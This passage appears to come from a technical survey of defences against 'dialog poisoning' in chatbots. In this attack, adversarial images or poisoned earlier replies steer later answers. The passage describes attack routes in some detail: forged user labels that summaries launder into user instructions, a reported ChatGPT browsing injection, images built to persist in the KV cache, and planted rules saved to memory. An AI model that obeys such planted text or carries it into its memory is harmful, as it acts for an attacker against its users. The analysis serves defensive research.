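Summaries often did better than the full history, and both summaries and the last exchange used only about an eighth of the context. One reason is that many messages don't depend on the history. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of the user messages after the first as new, self-contained requests. Omitting the model's earlier replies made little difference for these requests, but it made answers to follow-up questions worse. On those questions, GPT-5.2's answers without the replies won only about 30 percent of the comparisons.

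In the main experiment, other models had written the replies in the history, which came from the collections. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b gave better results with those replies omitted than with the full history. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for cases where a model relies too much on its earlier replies and carries errors, invented facts or habits of style from them into later answers. In one example, a user asks for code that uses one method of grouping data and later asks for code that uses a different method. The model copies a setting from the old code that doesn't belong in the new code. Without the earlier reply in its context, it writes the new code correctly.

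Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for such cases in 729 of GPT-5.2's answers and flagged 14.3 percent of them. In 39 cases, the most common kind, the answer stuck to an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else. Only six cases involved repeated habits of reasoning or style, the kind closest to lasting pirate speech. But ordinary replies rarely have a style as conspicuous as pirate speech, so this low number is weak evidence of how readily a model would copy such a style.

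The researchers then took the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96, which rules out length as the main cause. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because unrelated text contains no faulty code or false fact to carry over. Some answers would also probably have improved on any second attempt, since the researchers selected ones that had already gone wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text in its "earlier replies", so it evidently treated text in the assistant's turn as its own.

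*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) turns the idea into an inequality that should hold on average:

p(correct | user messages, earlier replies) < p(correct | user messages)

It cites Huang and colleagues as confirmation. Their test on 103 mathematical problems, which a simulated user revealed piece by piece, supports the inequality, because the models regained part of their lost accuracy when their earlier replies were omitted. But in the real conversations, omitting the replies lowered quality for three of the four models, so the inequality doesn't hold for chats in general.

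Since omission helps with some messages and hurts with others, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide each time. From features such as the type of request and the content of the conversation, it estimates the probability that the full history would give the better answer. It then subtracts a penalty for length:

score = p(full history is better) − λ × (length of the earlier replies / average length)

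The system keeps the model's earlier replies if the score reaches a threshold. The constant λ sets how much weight the operator gives to cost. With GPT-5.2, this method preserved over 99 percent of the performance of always using the full history, at 87 percent of the token cost.

The classifier was trained to predict answer quality in chats without an attacker, so it was not trained to detect the planted instructions used in dialog poisoning. It is also more likely to keep the model's earlier replies when the user asks follow-up questions, so a user who keeps asking about a photograph makes it more likely that a poisoned reply is kept.

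### What each setting would leave of the attack

Suppose an adversarial image at turn 1 produces a poisoned reply, y₁. The following table shows how each of the five settings would apply in this case. The results are inferred from how the settings work, assuming that the software processes the shortened history from scratch.

| History | Traces of the attack at turn 2 | Traces of the attack at turn 3 |
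|---|---|---|
| Full history | Image and y₁ | Image, y₁ and y₂ |
| Replies omitted | Image | Image |
| One-sentence summaries | Image and a summary of y₁ | Image and summaries of y₁ and y₂ |
| Last exchange only | Image and y₁ | y₂ |
| Everything deleted | None | None |

Dropping the model's earlier replies from the conversation prevents them from steering later answers, whether the attack depends on the first reply or on later ones that reinforce it. But the image remains because it is part of a user message. If the perturbation can change later answers without the replies, as in visual memory injection, this defence does nothing.

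Keeping only the last exchange doesn't protect the second answer. From turn 3 on, the image and y₁ have been dropped, and the attack survives only if y₂ restates the instruction or uses a style that the model copies.

### What a summary keeps

A summary might drop the instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) documents how summaries lose side constraints, which are conditions on how a model should carry out a task. An instruction about style is one such condition.

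However, developers often tell the summarising model to preserve such details. The instructions in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as quoted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), are to include constraints and user preferences. An older default prompt in Anthropic's developer software lists style requirements and any promises made to the user. A poisoned reply that announces pirate speech looks like both a style requirement and a promise. An instruction restated in several replies may be even more likely to stay in the summary. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes an attack that repeats a claim so that the summarising model treats it as important.

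Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied what happens when summaries contain an attacker's text. Their attacker plants a payment instruction in a document that a banking agent reads. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or a similar detail, and they marked it as suspicious in 219. When the attacker wrote the account number as ordinary data, with no instruction, most summaries repeated it without a warning.

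Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the planted text resembles anything found in legitimate content. Real bank records contain account numbers but no commands to an AI model. A declared intention falls in between, because models often say they will use a certain style when a user has asked for it. A summariser that has the whole conversation could detect that this user never asked. In Huang and colleagues' method, the model writes each one-sentence summary from the reply alone, so it cannot check this.

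A summary can also make the assistant's words look like the user's. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. If the summary mentions the promised pirate speech, the instruction moves from the assistant's turn, where OpenAI gives it no authority, to the user's turn. Fei and colleagues also cite a Codex user whose summary had turned the assistant's plan into the user's authorisation, though no attacker was involved.

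Their remedy still lets the agent read the summary, but derives the list of permitted actions only from the user's own messages, which the software copies word for word. Seven of 40 attacked runs ended in an action the attacker wanted without this remedy, and none did with it while the agent worked from the summary. The remedy restricts only the agent's actions, so it would stop a poisoned agent from making a payment the attacker wanted but not from giving a slanted recommendation.

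### Filtering role markers

An operator can also intervene before the reply enters the history. The simplest measure is to filter out role markers, which stops a forged user message but not a statement of what the model intends to do.

Forged speaker labels can still mislead software that summarises a conversation. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined nine open-source coding agents. Before summarising, five of them convert the conversation into plain text, with a text label before each message naming the speaker. If a file contains a fake user label, the summariser can't distinguish it from a real one. In 87 to 100 percent of the tests, the summary presented the attacker's line as the user's instruction. The other four store the speaker in a separate field that text can't imitate, and the attack never succeeded against them.

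The straightforward repair is to escape labels inside messages, altering them so that they no longer count as labels. Dabirsiaghi also tested a program that checks each statement the summary attributes to the user against what the user wrote. It caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2 percent of the legitimate content. Telling the summariser in its prompt to ignore injected instructions stopped only 13 to 25 percent.

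The fake labels came from files and web pages, but a forged user message in a model's reply would pass through the same software. If a summary misreports a model's promise as the user's wish, the comparison with the user's messages might help there too.

### Screening a reply before storing it

A filter can catch a declared intention only by assessing what the reply means. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a second model that acts as a firewall: it receives the user's task and a tool's output, and removes any instruction unrelated to the task before the agent reads the output. A chatbot could check its own replies in the same way. If the user asked only what a picture shows, an announcement about pirate speech is clearly unrelated to the task.

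A 2025 attack on ChatGPT shows why checking tool output may not be enough. According to *HackedGPT*, a report by the security company Tenable, ChatGPT leaves web browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which can't access the user's private data. Tenable's researchers put an instruction in a blog comment that made SearchGPT end its summary with a second instruction. That instruction became part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed it when the user sent the next message. The report includes demonstrations on GPT-4o and GPT-5.

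This attack poisons the dialog without an image, so it is direct evidence that an instruction in a chatbot's earlier reply can steer a later answer by itself in a widely used product. However, Tenable gives no success rate, and its instruction was a request rather than a declared intention.

Tenable also found a display bug that hid the instruction from the user but not from the model. The 2023 attack was limited by the chance that the user would notice a poisoned reply, and that chance depends on the website showing everything the model will read. A filter has to check the stored text, because the displayed version may be incomplete.

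Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, tested a defence that removes an agent's own text after an attack. Whenever the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message, the defence measures how much each part of the input contributes to that action. For an input C, a part X and an action Y, the contribution is

Δ = log p(Y | C) − log p(Y | C without X)

If a document contributes more than the user's request does, a second model removes the instructions from it. The defence also substitutes a placeholder for the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the document. When Kim and colleagues left that reasoning in place, the attacks' average success rate was 1.75 percent, compared with 0.29 percent when they removed it. Cleaning the documents had already stopped most attacks, but slightly more succeeded when the agent's own poisoned text stayed in the history.

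Screening can slow an agent down and reduce the share of normal tasks it completes. In a harder test, where the attacker could follow the conversation and adapt, the defence reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 percent. Normal tasks took 38 percent longer, and the agent completed 71 percent of them, down from 74 percent. PiGuard, a trained classifier that blocks suspicious text, reduced attack success to 6 percent, but the agent completed only 55 percent of normal tasks.

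The defence by Kim and colleagues would miss much dialog poisoning. It acts only before risky actions, so pirate speech or a biased recommendation would never trigger it. Because it removes one part of the input at a time, it would also miss cases where the image and the poisoned reply are each enough on its own to steer the model.

### Processing or dropping the image

Tests on self-interpreting images showed that JPEG compression and similar processing can weaken a perturbation before the model receives the image. This could prevent the model from producing the poisoned reply. But the processing also removes some detail from the image, and it is less effective against visible patches.

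A chatbot could instead drop the image after the first answer. This stopped the original visual memory injection, but Dobre and colleagues then optimised images to keep working after they were removed. Such an image changes what the model stores in the KV cache for the text that follows, and the model keeps using those stored results when it can no longer read the image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, these images still produced the attacker's choice of stock or political party in roughly 80 to 90 percent of the conversations.

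Some experimental systems summarise a conversation and keep the summary's stored results. The attack also worked against this method, succeeding in 70 percent of conversations even when the model lost access to the image right after the first answer, before it wrote the summary. The researchers counted only conversations in which neither the summary nor an earlier reply named the target. They also used the best of three attempts for each image and target, so a typical image would succeed less often.

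The attack never succeeded when the software reprocessed the same text with the unaltered picture. To reliably block attacks through images, a chatbot therefore has to discard the stored results along with the image. According to Dobre and colleagues, reprocessing takes time and can reduce accuracy on long tasks. Discarding the image also means the user can no longer ask about its details.

Dropping the image leaves a poisoned reply in the conversation. Replacing the image with a description written by the model could add another copy of the instruction.

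### What chat products document

Current products have more detailed documentation for developers than for ordinary users. Anthropic's API automatically removes the model's earlier thinking, which is its private reasoning. Anthropic's *Context editing* also offers developers rules for clearing old tool results and thinking, but lists none for ordinary replies. So this software is least likely to remove the replies that dialog poisoning relies on.

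When Claude summarises older turns, developers can keep recent ones word for word or supply their own summary prompt, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents typically start summarising when the conversation fills 90 to 95 percent of the context window. A short chat about a photograph never fills enough of the window to trigger summarising.

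A user who notices an odd reply might want to delete it and continue the conversation. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface that lets users correct or remove earlier turns, which it says existing systems don't support.

Starting a new chat is the usual remedy, but it can fail when the chatbot has saved memories. According to Tenable, ChatGPT's memory is on by default. The model can save information that the user asks it to remember or that it selects as important, and the software adds these notes to every later conversation. Tenable's researchers got ChatGPT to save an instruction that made it leak private data in each new chat.

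Warnings work better before a rule is saved to the chatbot's memory than afterwards. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a reminder not to save rules from outside sources without the user's consent greatly reduced how often images and PDF files planted one. Once a rule was in memory, a similar reminder hardly reduced the success of attacks in later sessions. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), no tested defence kept the agent from saving a planted rule, which then survived two harmless sessions. Neither experiment began with a poisoned reply, but a chatbot that announces a new way of speaking might well save it as a preference.

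### Defences by route

The table lists the options. Its entries for the two routes are largely inferences, because nobody has tested most of the options against dialog poisoning.

| Defence | Image route | Reply route | Main cost | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit earlier replies | Open | Closed | Worse answers to follow-up questions | An image that steers later answers by itself |
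| Summarise earlier replies | Open | Open if the summary keeps the instruction | An extra model call and lost detail | An instruction that resembles a preference or promise |
| Keep only the last exchange | Closed from turn 3 | Open if later replies pass the instruction or style on | Loss of older context | An instruction that each reply restates |
| Filter role markers | Open | Closed to forged user messages | Very little | A declared intention |
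| Screen replies for instructions | Open | Narrowed | Delay, and some harmless text lost | An instruction in innocent wording |
| Compress or clean the image | Narrowed | Narrowed, because the first reply may be clean | Lost picture detail | A visible patch |
| Drop the image, keep the KV cache | Narrowed | Open | No further questions about the picture | An image optimised to persist in the cache |
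| Drop the image and reprocess the text | Closed | Open | The same, plus computing time | A poisoned reply |
| Drop the image and all replies, and reprocess | Closed | Closed | The costs of both measures | An instruction already saved to memory |
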